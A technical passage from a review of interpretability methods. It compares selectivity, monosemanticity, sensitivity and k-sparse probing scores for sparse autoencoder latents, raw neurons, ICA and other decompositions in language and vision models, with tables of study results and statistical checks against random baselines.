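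A unit can separate concepts perfectly without being selective for any one of them. For example, a unit whose value is 1 on sports stories, 2 on business, 3 on world news and 4 on science scores 1, although it responds to all four topics. A unit that fires on every sports story and nothing else would score only 0.64, because it cannot distinguish the other three topics. With 14 concepts, such a unit would score 0.31.

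Fereidouni and colleagues avoid this problem by assigning a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all come from one concept. This gives the sports unit the right score, but a latent that fires on a single input also gets a 1. If absence of the concept counts as a second class, the formula gives latent A 0.73 and latent B 0.33, but the extra rule raises B to 1.

They used the score to compare SAEs with the raw representations (residual-stream coordinates) of Gemma-2-2B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the average score over all units in a layer on five labelled datasets.

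| Units | Part of speech | News topic | Emotion | DBpedia category | Named entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, raw | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| SAE, 16k latents, 116 active | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| SAE, 16k latents, 285 active | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| SAE, 65k latents, 93 active | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |
| SAE, 65k latents, 197 active | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
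| DeepSeek, raw | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.291 | 0.436 | 0.325 |
| DeepSeek, SAE | 0.597 | 0.698 | 0.643 | 0.718 | 0.698 |

The SAEs scored higher on every dataset, and at a given width, those with fewer active latents scored higher. It is hard to tell how much of this is selectivity. The rule for single-concept units can raise only the SAEs' averages, because every raw coordinate is active on every input. Wide, sparse SAEs probably also have the most latents that fire on just a few inputs, and these can easily score 1 by chance. The raw coordinates are also a weak baseline, easier to beat than MLP neurons would have been, because nothing in the residual stream favours its own axes over any others.

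Fereidouni and colleagues found similar results with a simpler count of shared units. They took the 80 units with the highest average activation for each part of speech. About 38% of these were common to all four parts of speech in Gemma's raw coordinates, compared with 18% in the smaller SAE. Even the latents that separated news topics well were not selective for one topic. A story about Microsoft and Dell winning a military software contract produced an activation that was typical of business stories but shifted towards the science and technology range. All six mixed-topic stories the researchers examined showed the same kind of shift.

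The best evidence that the score measures something useful comes from their attempts to erase concepts. They reduced each activation in proportion to the probability that it came from the target concept, then measured how much more the model's accuracy and confidence in its predictions fell on that concept than on the others. Counting accuracy and confidence separately, the difference was larger with SAEs than with raw coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons on Gemma. When they set the relevant units to zero instead, SAEs did better in only 19 of 40. Across both models, separability had a correlation of 0.77 with the average precision of four partial erasure methods. This correlation pools raw coordinates with SAE latents, so other differences between the two kinds of unit could contribute to it.

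### Scoring a whole decomposition

A decomposition may have one good latent for a concept or many partial ones, and scores for single units don't distinguish these cases. The Feature Monosemanticity Score addresses this by measuring how a concept classifier's performance changes when latents are removed or added (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026, *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*). If one latent holds the concept, removing it should lower performance sharply, and adding others should raise it only a little. This is close to what k-sparse probes measure.

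Research on disentanglement produced two other scores of this kind. The mutual information gap finds the two latents with the most information about a concept, I₁ and I₂, and divides the difference by the concept's entropy:

(I₁ − I₂) / H(concept).

The final score is the average over concepts. In the earlier example of two neurons that record concepts A and B, one neuron has a full bit of information about concept A and the other has none, so the gap is 1. After a rotation of 45 degrees, each direction has half a bit and the gap is 0. In the 1,000-input example, latents A and B account for 40% and 16% of the concept's entropy, a gap of about 0.25. The gap is badly suited to wide SAEs, which may have several latents for the same concept, because two identical latents that both track a concept perfectly would have a gap of 0.

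DCI completeness starts from a predictor that uses all D latents. If ρᵢ is latent i's share of the total importance for predicting a concept, completeness is

1 + Σᵢ ρᵢ log_D ρᵢ.

The score is 1 when only one latent contributes and 0 when all latents contribute equally, so it measures concentration. In the same framework, a separate score called disentanglement applies this formula to one latent's importance across concepts, which is closer to selectivity.

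Completeness depends on the number of latents, D, because its logarithm has base D. If a concept is spread evenly over 128 units, completeness is 0.36 in a layer with 2,048 raw coordinates but 0.50 in an SAE with 16,384 latents. An SAE can therefore appear to concentrate a concept better than the raw representation even when both use the same number of units.

### Scores that need no labels

All the scores so far depend on a list of labelled concepts, so they can be too low or too high. A latent that is perfectly selective for an unlabelled property can get a low score, and a latent that responds to several things can get a high score if only one of them is on the list. In a dataset with four news topics, for example, a latent that fires on sums of money could score as selective for business.

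One response is to check whether the inputs that activate a latent resemble each other. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, do this with a second image network, the encoder, which turns every image into a vector. Let sₙₘ be the cosine similarity between the vectors of images n and m, and let aₙ be the unit's activation on image n, rescaled so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. Their Monosemanticity Score is the average similarity of all pairs of different images, weighted by activation:

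MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ.

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs. But the paper describes the score as a weighted average and reports values of up to 1.00, which is consistent only with dividing by the sum of the weights.

Pach and colleagues applied the score to CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, and to SAEs trained on its activations. The figures below are for CLIP's last layer and a Matryoshka SAE. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first few latents must reconstruct the activation by themselves, and larger groups then add detail.

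| Units | Best score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| SAE, same width | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| SAE, 4 times as wide | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| SAE, 16 times as wide | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| SAE, 64 times as wide | 1.00 | 0.13 |

The best score rises with width, but the mean falls after an initial rise. A wider SAE has more candidates for the best score, and a latent that fires on only two nearly identical images would score close to 1. The more informative result is that about 90% of the SAE's latents scored higher than the original units even without any extra latents. The mean score also depended strongly on sparsity, falling from 0.37 with one active latent per image to 0.07 with 50, while the share of variance explained rose from 31% to 75%.

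A raw coordinate could score 0.01 even if the images that activate it most strongly were similar to one another. An SAE latent is zero on most images, so the score compares only the few that activate it. A raw coordinate usually varies around some average, so after rescaling, most images get a middling weight and the score is close to the average similarity of all image pairs. This would explain why the raw scores barely differed, with a standard deviation of 0.0002. When Pach and colleagues used another version of CLIP as the encoder, the raw average was 0.48, close to the average similarity of 0.52 that Filus and Pokuciński measured between CLIP's vectors on a different image collection. The SAE averages with this encoder were between 0.52 and 0.63, a much smaller advantage. A fairer test would compare only the images that activate each raw coordinate most strongly.

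People broadly agreed with the score. Pach and colleagues showed online workers the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units, and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 pairs, the majority choice matched the score about 79% of the time. Agreement was only 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, but above 90% when they differed most.

The score favours narrow concepts over broad ones. On photographs of plants and animals, the first group of latents in a Matryoshka SAE averaged 0.06 and the last group averaged 0.24, and the later groups mostly corresponded to finer divisions of the taxonomy. A latent that tracked "animal" perfectly would probably score lower than one that tracked "koala", because animals look less alike than koalas do.

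Filus and Pokuciński remove the need for an encoder. They describe each image n by the set Bₙ of SAE latents that exceed their own average training activation on it. For any two images that activate a given latent, they calculate the Tversky index, which comes from a psychological theory of similarity:

|Bₙ ∩ Bₘ| / ( |Bₙ ∩ Bₘ| + α|Bₙ ∖ Bₘ| + β|Bₘ ∖ Bₙ| ).

The latent's score is the average over many such pairs. With α and β set to 1, two images with ten active latents each, four of them shared, score 4/(4 + 6 + 6) = 0.25. The idea is that a latent for bird wings will usually fire along with latents for beaks and feathers, while an unselective latent will fire with a more varied mix of latents.

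On SAEs trained on the image network DINOv3, the Tversky score's correlation with the Monosemanticity Score was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 configurations. Agreement varied more for CLIP, whose vectors are all fairly similar to one another. For CLIP, the Tversky score was also better than the Monosemanticity Score at predicting how much a classifier's accuracy on a class would fall when the latents most relevant to that class were removed.

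The Tversky score replaces labels with the assumption that a concept has a typical context. A latent for the colour red could be perfectly selective and still score poorly, because red objects appear in all kinds of scenes. If an SAE recovered fully independent concepts, the ideal case for ICA, one latent's firing would not help predict another's, so all the latents would score low even though each tracked one concept. The score also needs latents that are off most of the time, so it isn't suitable for comparing an SAE with dense raw coordinates.

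### Latents that miss their own concept

Neither of these label-free scores accounts for inputs on which a latent should have fired but didn't, so neither would reveal latent B's main weakness. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure these misses without naming the concept. They collect 15 texts that activate a latent, ask a language model for ten new texts with the same relevant property, and count how many activate it.

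The method was first applied to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B. Most of the 2,061 latents tested did well. Of the 1,347 that an automated test rated as highly interpretable, 82 (6%) responded to at most half of the new texts and 23 (2%) to at most a fifth, so low sensitivity was uncommon among these latents.

Poor imitation is an unlikely explanation for most of the new texts' failures to activate their latents. Human annotators rated 62 of the failed texts without knowing which texts were which. They judged 79% of them indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate the latent.

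Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. At a fixed width, SAEs with more active latents were more sensitive. By contrast, Fereidouni and colleagues found that separability was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. Choosing an SAE by its selectivity score alone may therefore yield latents that miss more instances of their concepts.

The true decline with width could be larger than measured. Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that often stopped firing when the surrounding text was shortened, which removed 51% of latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger. The remaining latents were common and needed little context, which probably made them easier to activate with new texts. The study covers only SAEs, so it doesn't show whether raw neurons are more or less sensitive.

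### Raw neurons in larger models

The baseline set by the raw representation changes with model size, because some neurons become more selective as models grow. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied MLP neurons in language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. They ran two independently trained models on the same inputs and looked for "Rosetta neurons", which are pairs whose activations correlated more strongly with each other than with those of any other neuron in the opposite model. The number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of all neurons falls to about 40% of what it was.

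For language models, Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity from the neuron's output. They calculated the cosine similarity between the direction the neuron writes and the output vector of every token in the vocabulary, and then took the excess kurtosis of these similarities:

E[(s − μ)⁴]/σ⁴ − 3.

The selectivity score is zero when a neuron's activations follow a bell curve and large when a few tokens stand out from the rest. In the Pythia models, the average score rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and fell towards zero for the others. For vision models, GPT-5.4 judged whether each neuron's 20 most activating images shared one coherent feature. The share of neurons that passed also rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and fell for the rest.

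They explain this as competition for limited space. Suppose the concept of rank r has importance proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1, and define its isolation as the ratio of signal to interference in the neuron that represents it best. If isolating a concept has diminishing returns and the total isolation available grows in proportion to the number of neurons N, the best allocation isolates only the concepts up to some rank r₀, which grows as N^(1/β). Each of these concepts has isolation (r₀/r)^β − 1. As N grows, more concepts become isolated, and those already isolated become more so. The remaining neurons hold mixtures of a growing number of less important concepts. The observed powers of 0.5 to 0.7 would correspond to a β of about 1.4 to 2.

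Both measures are proxies for selectivity. Kurtosis reflects which tokens a neuron promotes, but a neuron could promote one kind of token in response to several unrelated inputs. A test with labels gives more direct evidence, though only for one neuron. Dravid and colleagues took a Rosetta neuron that responds to JavaScript and used its activations to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection in several programming languages. This neuron achieved an F1 of 0.98, while a non-Rosetta neuron that also fired on JavaScript achieved 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 from random selection. For a concept like this one, an SAE could easily outperform the average raw neuron without improving on the best one.

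## Predicting a concept from a few directions

A concept may be hard to predict from any single latent but easy to predict from three or four together. A k-sparse probe predicts the concept from at most k latents, and plotting its accuracy as k increases shows how concentrated the concept is in a given set of directions.

### How a k-sparse probe works

The procedure is the same for neurons, principal components and SAE latents:

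1. Run the network on labelled examples and record one activation vector for each example, either at the last token or as an average over all tokens.
2. Rewrite these vectors in the chosen directions. For the raw representation, this step does nothing.
3. Rank the latents by how well they distinguish training examples with the concept from those without it, and keep the top k.
4. Train a new linear classifier, usually a logistic regression, on those k latents alone.
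5. Score the classifier on examples that played no part in the earlier steps, then repeat for other values of k.

Step 4 needs a new classifier because the weights that suit a probe on all latents rarely suit a probe on a few. The choice in step 1 also matters because an average over a whole text can show, for example, that a neuron responds to French, but not whether it responds to all French words or only to nouns.

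### Choosing the latents

Finding the best set of k latents is NP-hard. A layer with 2,048 neurons has about 300 trillion sets of five, so researchers can't try them all. The most common shortcut is to rank latents individually by the absolute difference between their average activations on inputs with and without the concept. Another is to train a probe on all latents with an L1 penalty (a penalty on the sum of absolute weights) and keep the k latents with the largest weights.

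Ranking latents one at a time can miss a set that predicts a concept well together. Suppose two independent concepts, A and B, are each present in half of all inputs. Latents 1 and 2 both equal the number of these concepts present, and latent 3 indicates only whether B is present.

| A present | B present | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 1 | 1 | 0 |
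| no | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| yes | yes | 2 | 2 | 1 |

For concept A, the difference in averages is 1 for latents 1 and 2, and 0 for latent 3. The ranking therefore selects latents 1 and 2, which predict A with only 75% accuracy because latent 2 duplicates latent 1. Latents 1 and 3 would predict A perfectly, since subtracting latent 3 from latent 1 leaves A. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found such duplicates in several SAE designs, particularly the standard one with a ReLU.

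The ranking also depends on the scale of each latent. A latent that is 1 on every example with the concept and 0 everywhere else has a difference of 1. A latent that is 30 on a tenth of those examples and 0 everywhere else has a difference of 3, so it ranks higher despite missing 90% of the examples with the concept.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al., 2023) proposed two methods that consider latents jointly. Adaptive thresholding trains a probe on many latents, drops those with the smallest weights, retrains on the rest and repeats until few remain. In the example, it would keep latent 3 because a joint probe would give that latent a large negative weight. Optimal sparse probing searches directly for the best set of k latents. Its cutting-plane algorithm repeatedly tightens a bound on how well any such set could do, and stops when the best set found reaches that bound. Reaching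 the bound proves that no other set of the same size fits the training data better, but the method is only practical for small k.

Both methods save time by first discarding latents with small differences in averages. A strict enough filter would remove latent 3 before the search began, and the proof of optimality covers only the latents that remain. A poor score at small k may therefore mean that the search missed the right latents, not that the concept is spread across many.

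### Reading the curve

If accuracy is high at k = 1 and barely rises as k increases, one latent is enough to predict the concept. If accuracy climbs slowly, the information is spread over many latents.

*ESSI* (Baker, 2026) reduces the curve to a single number, the smallest k at which a probe reaches 95% of the accuracy of a probe on all latents. The method finds SAE latents for objects in the image generator SDXL. A segmentation model marks which patches contain the object, and a binary search tries values of k up to 64. This rule can be too lenient for small objects. If an object covers 5% of patches and the full probe is 98% accurate, the target is 93.1%, which is lower than the 95% accuracy of a probe that always predicts "absent".

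A slow climb has several possible causes. The network may store the concept in superposition, or the concept may be a combination of simpler ones. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of athletes, which a network might represent with a separate neuron for each sport. Each neuron would miss most athletes, but together they would cover them all. Researchers can recognise this case because only one of the neurons fires for any given athlete. That test fails for a concept such as "living female soccer player", which a network might represent with three neurons that fire together, for being alive, being female and playing soccer. In an SAE, feature absorption could have a similar effect, because a probe for a general concept would need to include the specific latents that fire instead of the general one in some cases.

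One latent can predict a concept well without being selective for it. For each of 21 compound terms, such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues found many single neurons that almost perfectly distinguished the term from cases where either word appeared in a different pair. But in a much larger body of text, the same neurons also fired on a wide variety of unrelated phrases, so the original test alone would have made one neuron seem sufficient when it wasn't. Adding up the activations of three such neurons did separate "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed, because each neuron responded to different unrelated phrases.

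The negative examples, those without the concept, determine what a probe can show. If a probe is meant to detect politicians, a neuron for politics in general would pass when the negative examples are all other people, and a neuron for people would pass when they are random words. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, although titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the others came from section headings, which were too rare among the negative examples to lower the score.

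At k = 1, precision and recall can help explain an imperfect match. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for passive verbs, they found a neuron that fired on all of them but also on neighbouring prepositions, giving high recall but low precision. A probe for verbs found a neuron that fired on most verbs but not on passive ones, giving high precision but lower recall. Neither neuron fits a standard grammatical category, so their scores depend partly on how grammarians divide up language.

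### Early results on neurons and single latents

Gurnee and colleagues probed the MLP neurons of seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 concepts. They limited each probe to k neurons and varied k from 256 down to 1. Some single neurons, mostly in the middle layers, identified the context of a passage very well. One fired on the word "return" only in code written in Go. Another fired on French text. Setting a French neuron to zero increased the model's prediction error on French by 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest, so a neuron that predicts a concept well may make little difference to the output.

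On average, larger models represented concepts with fewer neurons. This was true of programming languages and facts about people, but parts of speech and compound terms needed about the same number at every size, and the smallest models used the fewest neurons for some simple properties of text. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models can replace one general neuron with several specific ones. A small model might have one neuron for capitalised words, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouted words. The general concept would then be spread across more neurons, even if each new neuron were more selective than the old one.

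To test whether the neurons' axes mattered, they also multiplied the activations by random matrices and repeated the search for directions that predict compound terms. The best 50 neurons predicted the terms better than the best 50 random directions. This is evidence that MLP neurons concentrate these concepts more than arbitrary directions do.

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues fitted a separate one-latent probe to every SAE latent and recorded the best probe for each labelled task. This method shows whether an SAE contains a good latent for a concept, but it again favours larger SAEs.

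### Are SAE probes useful in practice?

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of SAE probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They expected SAEs to make probes less accurate, because an SAE loses some information when it rewrites an activation. But they also expected SAEs to help when labelled data are scarce or unreliable, because if a few latents correspond to the right concept, a probe on those latents has less to learn.

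Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 tasks with yes-or-no answers. These ranged from simple ones, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room", to difficult ones, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence logically implies another. The main experiments used the last token's residual-stream activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where probes on the raw activations performed best. The SAEs had about 16,000, 131,000 or one million latents. For each SAE, the researchers ranked the latents by difference in averages and trained logistic regressions on the top 16 and the top 128.

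They chose these settings after a preliminary comparison of SAEs. Probes did better when the SAE had more active latents per token, while the total number of latents made little difference. As k rose from 1 to 512, scores improved on almost every task, usually smoothly. Most of these concepts were therefore not confined to the one or two latents that the ranking put first.

#### Adding SAE probes to existing methods

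Kantamneni and colleagues compared the SAE probes with five methods that used the raw activation vector: logistic regression, logistic regression on the leading principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. To imitate someone choosing a probe for real use, they trained every method and picked the one with the highest AUROC on a validation set. They recorded that method's AUROC on a separate test set, then added the SAE probes to the available methods and repeated the procedure. The benefit of SAE probes is the change in test score:

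gain = AUROC(chosen from all methods) − AUROC(chosen from the five raw methods).

The gain can be negative. If a raw probe scored 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on the test, and an SAE probe scored 0.91 and 0.88, the procedure would choose the SAE probe for its higher validation score and lose 0.01 on the test. Choosing the best SAE by its test score would hide such losses.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Using several SAE probes may have contributed, since it made it more likely that one would do well in validation by luck. But SAE probes also scored lower on average when Kantamneni and colleagues compared them directly with the raw methods, so the selection procedure alone does not explain the result.

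They then tried four situations where they thought SAE probes might have an advantage.

| Situation | What changed | SAE probes' result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples had the concept | No meaningful average gain |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels were wrong | No meaningful average gain |
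| Shifted test data | Test texts in another language or an altered form | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two situations, the validation set has wrong labels or the wrong kind of text, so it predicts test performance poorly. For these, they therefore compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression on the raw vector.

When data are scarce, the large number of latents in an SAE may offset some of its advantage. Suppose there are ten training examples with the concept and ten without, and a latent's values are continuous and unrelated to the concept. The probability that this latent separates the two groups perfectly is 2/C(20, 10), or about 1 in 92,000. A few thousand raw coordinates would probably include no perfect match, but a million independent latents would include about 11. These would rank near the top despite being useless on new data. Real SAE latents are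 neither continuous nor independent, so this estimate is rough. With 1,024 training examples, chance matches should be much rarer, which fits the finding that the number of latents made little difference.

#### What the best latents respond to

The tests on shifted data show how a latent can seem to detect a concept better than it does. One latent predicted whether an English text contained "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 after Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French. The latent did not respond to the French phrase, and it responded less to translations into other languages than to the English. It detected the English phrase well but was not very sensitive to the concept.

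Removing apparently irrelevant latents did not undo the drop in AUROC on shifted data. For three tasks with shifted data, a language model ranked the top eight latents by relevance, using written descriptions of what they respond to. On two of the tasks, keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it.

For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues also looked for the best single latent among the 128 with the largest differences in averages. Some of the best latents had little to do with the concept.

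| Task | AUROC of best latent | What the latent seems to track |
|---|---|---|
| Text contains "living room" | 0.999 | Living rooms and parlours |
| Athlete plays basketball | 0.943 | Basketball teams, players and terms |
| Historical figure is male | 0.892 | References to women |
| Headline dates from Obama's presidency | 0.782 | Strings of numbers |
| News story belongs to a given topic (three tasks) | 0.988–0.991 | Length of the text |

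The latent for historical figures is informative because it responds to the opposite class. The last row is more worrying, because the same latent predicted three different news topics almost perfectly, and it could not have been selective for all of them. The examples with and without each topic probably differed in length, so even a near-perfect one-latent probe can reflect a flaw in the dataset rather than a concept in the network.

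Latents can also help find labelling errors. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent was active on many ungrammatical sentences that had been labelled grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with the original label on 25% of them. Logistic regression on the raw vector also exposed many of the errors. Judged against the language models' answers, logistic regression, the single latent and a probe on 128 latents had about the same overall accuracy. On the disputed sentences, the single latent was the most accurate and logistic regression the least. Since their overall accuracy was similar, the latent must have avoided learning some of the labelling errors but missed other information, which made it less accurate on the undisputed sentences.

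Another latent showed that AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a full stop and human-written ones with a space. The logistic regression led to the same discovery when it was run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, because it responded most strongly to punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that existing catalogues of latents and their descriptions make this kind of search easier. Separate latents can also reveal several patterns in a dataset, whereas a probe on the full vector may show only the strongest.

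#### Stronger baselines and newer SAEs

Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Those probes used each latent's maximum value over all tokens instead of its value at the last one. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which SAE probes beat the raw methods rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the raw probes could still see only the last token. Taking the maximum of each raw coordinate would not have been a fair remedy, because individual residual-stream coordinates have no special meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained a raw probe to decide which tokens to attend to:

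score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), with aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q).

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, q determines each token's weight, and v is used to predict the concept from the activations. When the raw methods included this probe, and both raw and SAE methods could use one or more tokens, SAE probes won on only 8.7% of tasks.

The main results were similar on Llama-3.1-8B, although SAE probes did clearly better on a few tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues did not repeat the tests on shifted data for this model. They also compared eight SAE designs, dating from October 2023 to December 2024, on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs gave slightly better probes with k = 16, but the trend was not statistically significant.

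On AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, SAEs were also not competitive with simple supervised methods for detecting concepts, including projection onto the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. These results do not prove that SAE latents fail to match the concepts in a network. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a probe built on the network's true concepts might do only slightly better than one that is free to learn any direction.

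### ICA and newer dictionaries

Liu and Han tested which decomposition predicts concepts most accurately from a fixed number of latents. They compared ICA with PCA, public SAEs and ITDA, which builds a dictionary of directions with little training. They used eight datasets from SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, and averaged the results over two layers each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. SAEBench averages each latent's activation over all tokens in a text, selects the k latents whose averages differ most between classes, and measures the accuracy of a probe trained on them.

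ICA performed consistently better than PCA and ITDA, and about as well as the SAEs, even though the SAEs had far more latents to choose from. On one layer of Gemma, ICA also outperformed smaller versions of a Matryoshka SAE. Liu and Han conclude that non-Gaussianity is a better guide to useful directions than variance. This is a reasonable explanation for ICA's lead over PCA, since both methods are linear and have the same limit on the number of directions.

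These results are harder to compare with ordinary probes on raw activations because Liu and Han split each PCA and ICA component into two halves that the probe can use separately. One half holds the component's positive values and the other holds the size of its negative values. If a component is 1 on one token and −1 on another, its average is zero, but each half has an average of 0.5, so the halves preserve information that averaging the original component would lose. If the split happens before the averaging, as the SAE-style setup implies, a fair comparison would have to split the raw coordinates in the same way.

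Choi and colleagues used probes for a different purpose, to check whether a more reproducible decomposition is still good at predicting concepts. Their method, ConSDL, replaces an SAE's encoder with a separate optimisation for each activation x. It looks for non-negative latent values a that minimise

½‖x − Da − b‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ,

where D contains the directions, b is an offset and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. It then recalculates the non-zero values without the penalty, which would otherwise make them too small. A further penalty during training discourages latents that are active together from having similar directions. Across 36 settings, ConSDL's directions agreed more closely between training runs than those of six SAE designs, by 17.6% relative to their average. Its latent values agreed more closely by 35.9%.

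The probing results cover two image networks, CLIP and DINOv2, and two language models, Pythia-160M and GPT-2 Small. Each decomposition had 12,288 latents, 16 times the number of dimensions, with about 128 active at once. The image scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, averaged over six datasets. This area is high only if a probe can find most cases without many false positives. The language scores are AUROCs, averaged over the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues collected.

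| Method | CLIP, k = 1 / 5 | DINOv2, k = 1 / 5 | Pythia, k = 1 / 5 | GPT-2, k = 1 / 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.45 / 0.53 | 0.70 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.79 |
| TopK SAE | 0.46 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.53 | 0.72 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 0.80 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.45 / 0.52 | 0.43 / 0.53 | 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 0.80 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.42 / 0.46 | 0.42 / 0.51 | 0.72 / 0.79 | 0.74 / 0.79 |
| MP-SAE | 0.49 / 0.57 | 0.44 / 0.54 | 0.67 / 0.74 | 0.67 / 0.75 |
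| iSAE | 0.24 / 0.50 | 0.24 / 0.47 | 0.73 / 0.79 | 0.74 / 0.80 |
| ConSDL | 0.52 / 0.55 | 0.44 / 0.50 | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.79 |

ConSDL had the best single latents on CLIP, but with five latents it did worse than most other methods on DINOv2 and slightly worse than several on Pythia. Greater agreement between runs therefore did not make these concepts more concentrated overall. One value of k is not enough to compare methods, because their ranking can change with k. On images, iSAE's single latents scored about half as well as those of the other methods, but with five latents it scored higher than the Matryoshka SAE on CLIP and came fairly close to the other methods on DINOv2.

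The labels may also be too broad for ConSDL's latents to score well. On CLIP, a latent in the ReLU SAE responded to beer-related objects in general, while ConSDL had separate latents for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. A probe for a broad class might need several such latents, even if each was selective for something narrower. However, CLIP is also where ConSDL did best with one latent, so this cannot explain all the differences.

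### Concentration and usefulness

These studies make two comparisons that are easy to confuse. Comparing k latents with k raw coordinates tests whether a decomposition concentrates a concept. Comparing k latents with a probe on the full raw vector tests whether the decomposition helps someone who only wants to detect the concept. Suppose the best raw coordinate has an AUROC of 0.65, the best latent 0.90, and a probe on the full vector 0.95. The decomposition has concentrated the concept considerably, but the probe on the full vector is still the better detector.

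| Study | Comparison at equal k | Comparison with the full raw vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | MLP neurons and random directions | No |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | SAEs of different sizes and designs | Yes, with several kinds of probe |
| Liu and Han | ICA, PCA, ITDA and SAEs | No |
| Choi and colleagues | ConSDL and six SAE designs | No |

None of the four studies compares k latents of a decomposition with k raw coordinates on the same tasks. Liu and Han, and Choi and colleagues, show which decompositions concentrate concepts best, but not whether any improves on the raw representation. Combining studies does not fill this gap either, because Gurnee and colleagues tested MLP neurons, Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE latents from the residual stream, and the two studies used different models and mostly different tasks and scores.

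A direct test would plot how well raw coordinates, PCA, ICA and SAE latents perform on the same tasks at the same layer, with a horizontal line for a probe on the full vector. It would need to treat tokens and negative values the same way for every method and control for the number of candidates, for example with a frozen baseline that has as many latents as the SAE. Since residual-stream coordinates are a weak baseline, the strictest version would compare MLP neurons with a decomposition of the same neuron activations.

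## Checks against random directions and random networks

A latent can look selective because someone picked it as the best of many, or because almost any direction in an informative activation vector carries some information about the concept. Testing on new data removes the first effect but not the second. To measure how much the second contributes to a score, researchers use decompositions with random directions, or apply an ordinary decomposition to a network with random weights.

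### The best of many latents

If a latent has no connection with a concept, its AUROC on a finite sample will still rarely be exactly 0.5. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples and no ties, its standard error is

√( (n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋) ).

With 100 examples of each kind, the standard error is about 0.041. The largest of 65,536 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 4.3 standard errors above the mean, so the best of 65,536 uninformative latents would score about 0.5 + 4.3 × 0.041 ≈ 0.68. The figure is probably lower for real SAE latents because they are correlated with one another and have many ties at zero.

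Adding examples helps much more than reducing the number of candidates. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 residual-stream coordinates, and the best of that many uninformative latents would still reach 0.64. With 1,000 examples of each kind, the best of 65,536 would reach only 0.56.

Choosing the latent on one set of examples and scoring it on another removes the problem, because an uninformative latent has an expected AUROC of 0.5 on new data. The k-sparse probes in the previous section already do this.

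### Partial information in random directions

Suppose that the activations with a concept and those without it form two round clouds of the same size, whose centres are D standard deviations apart. Projecting them onto a direction at an angle θ to the line between the centres reduces the gap to D cos θ. The AUROC is then

Φ(D cos θ / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. If D is 4, the ideal direction has an AUROC of 0.998. In 2,304 dimensions, the best of 65,536 random directions has a cosine of about 0.09 with the ideal one, which gives an AUROC of 0.60. But if the activations vary along only 50 dimensions, the best cosine is about 0.56 and the AUROC is 0.94.

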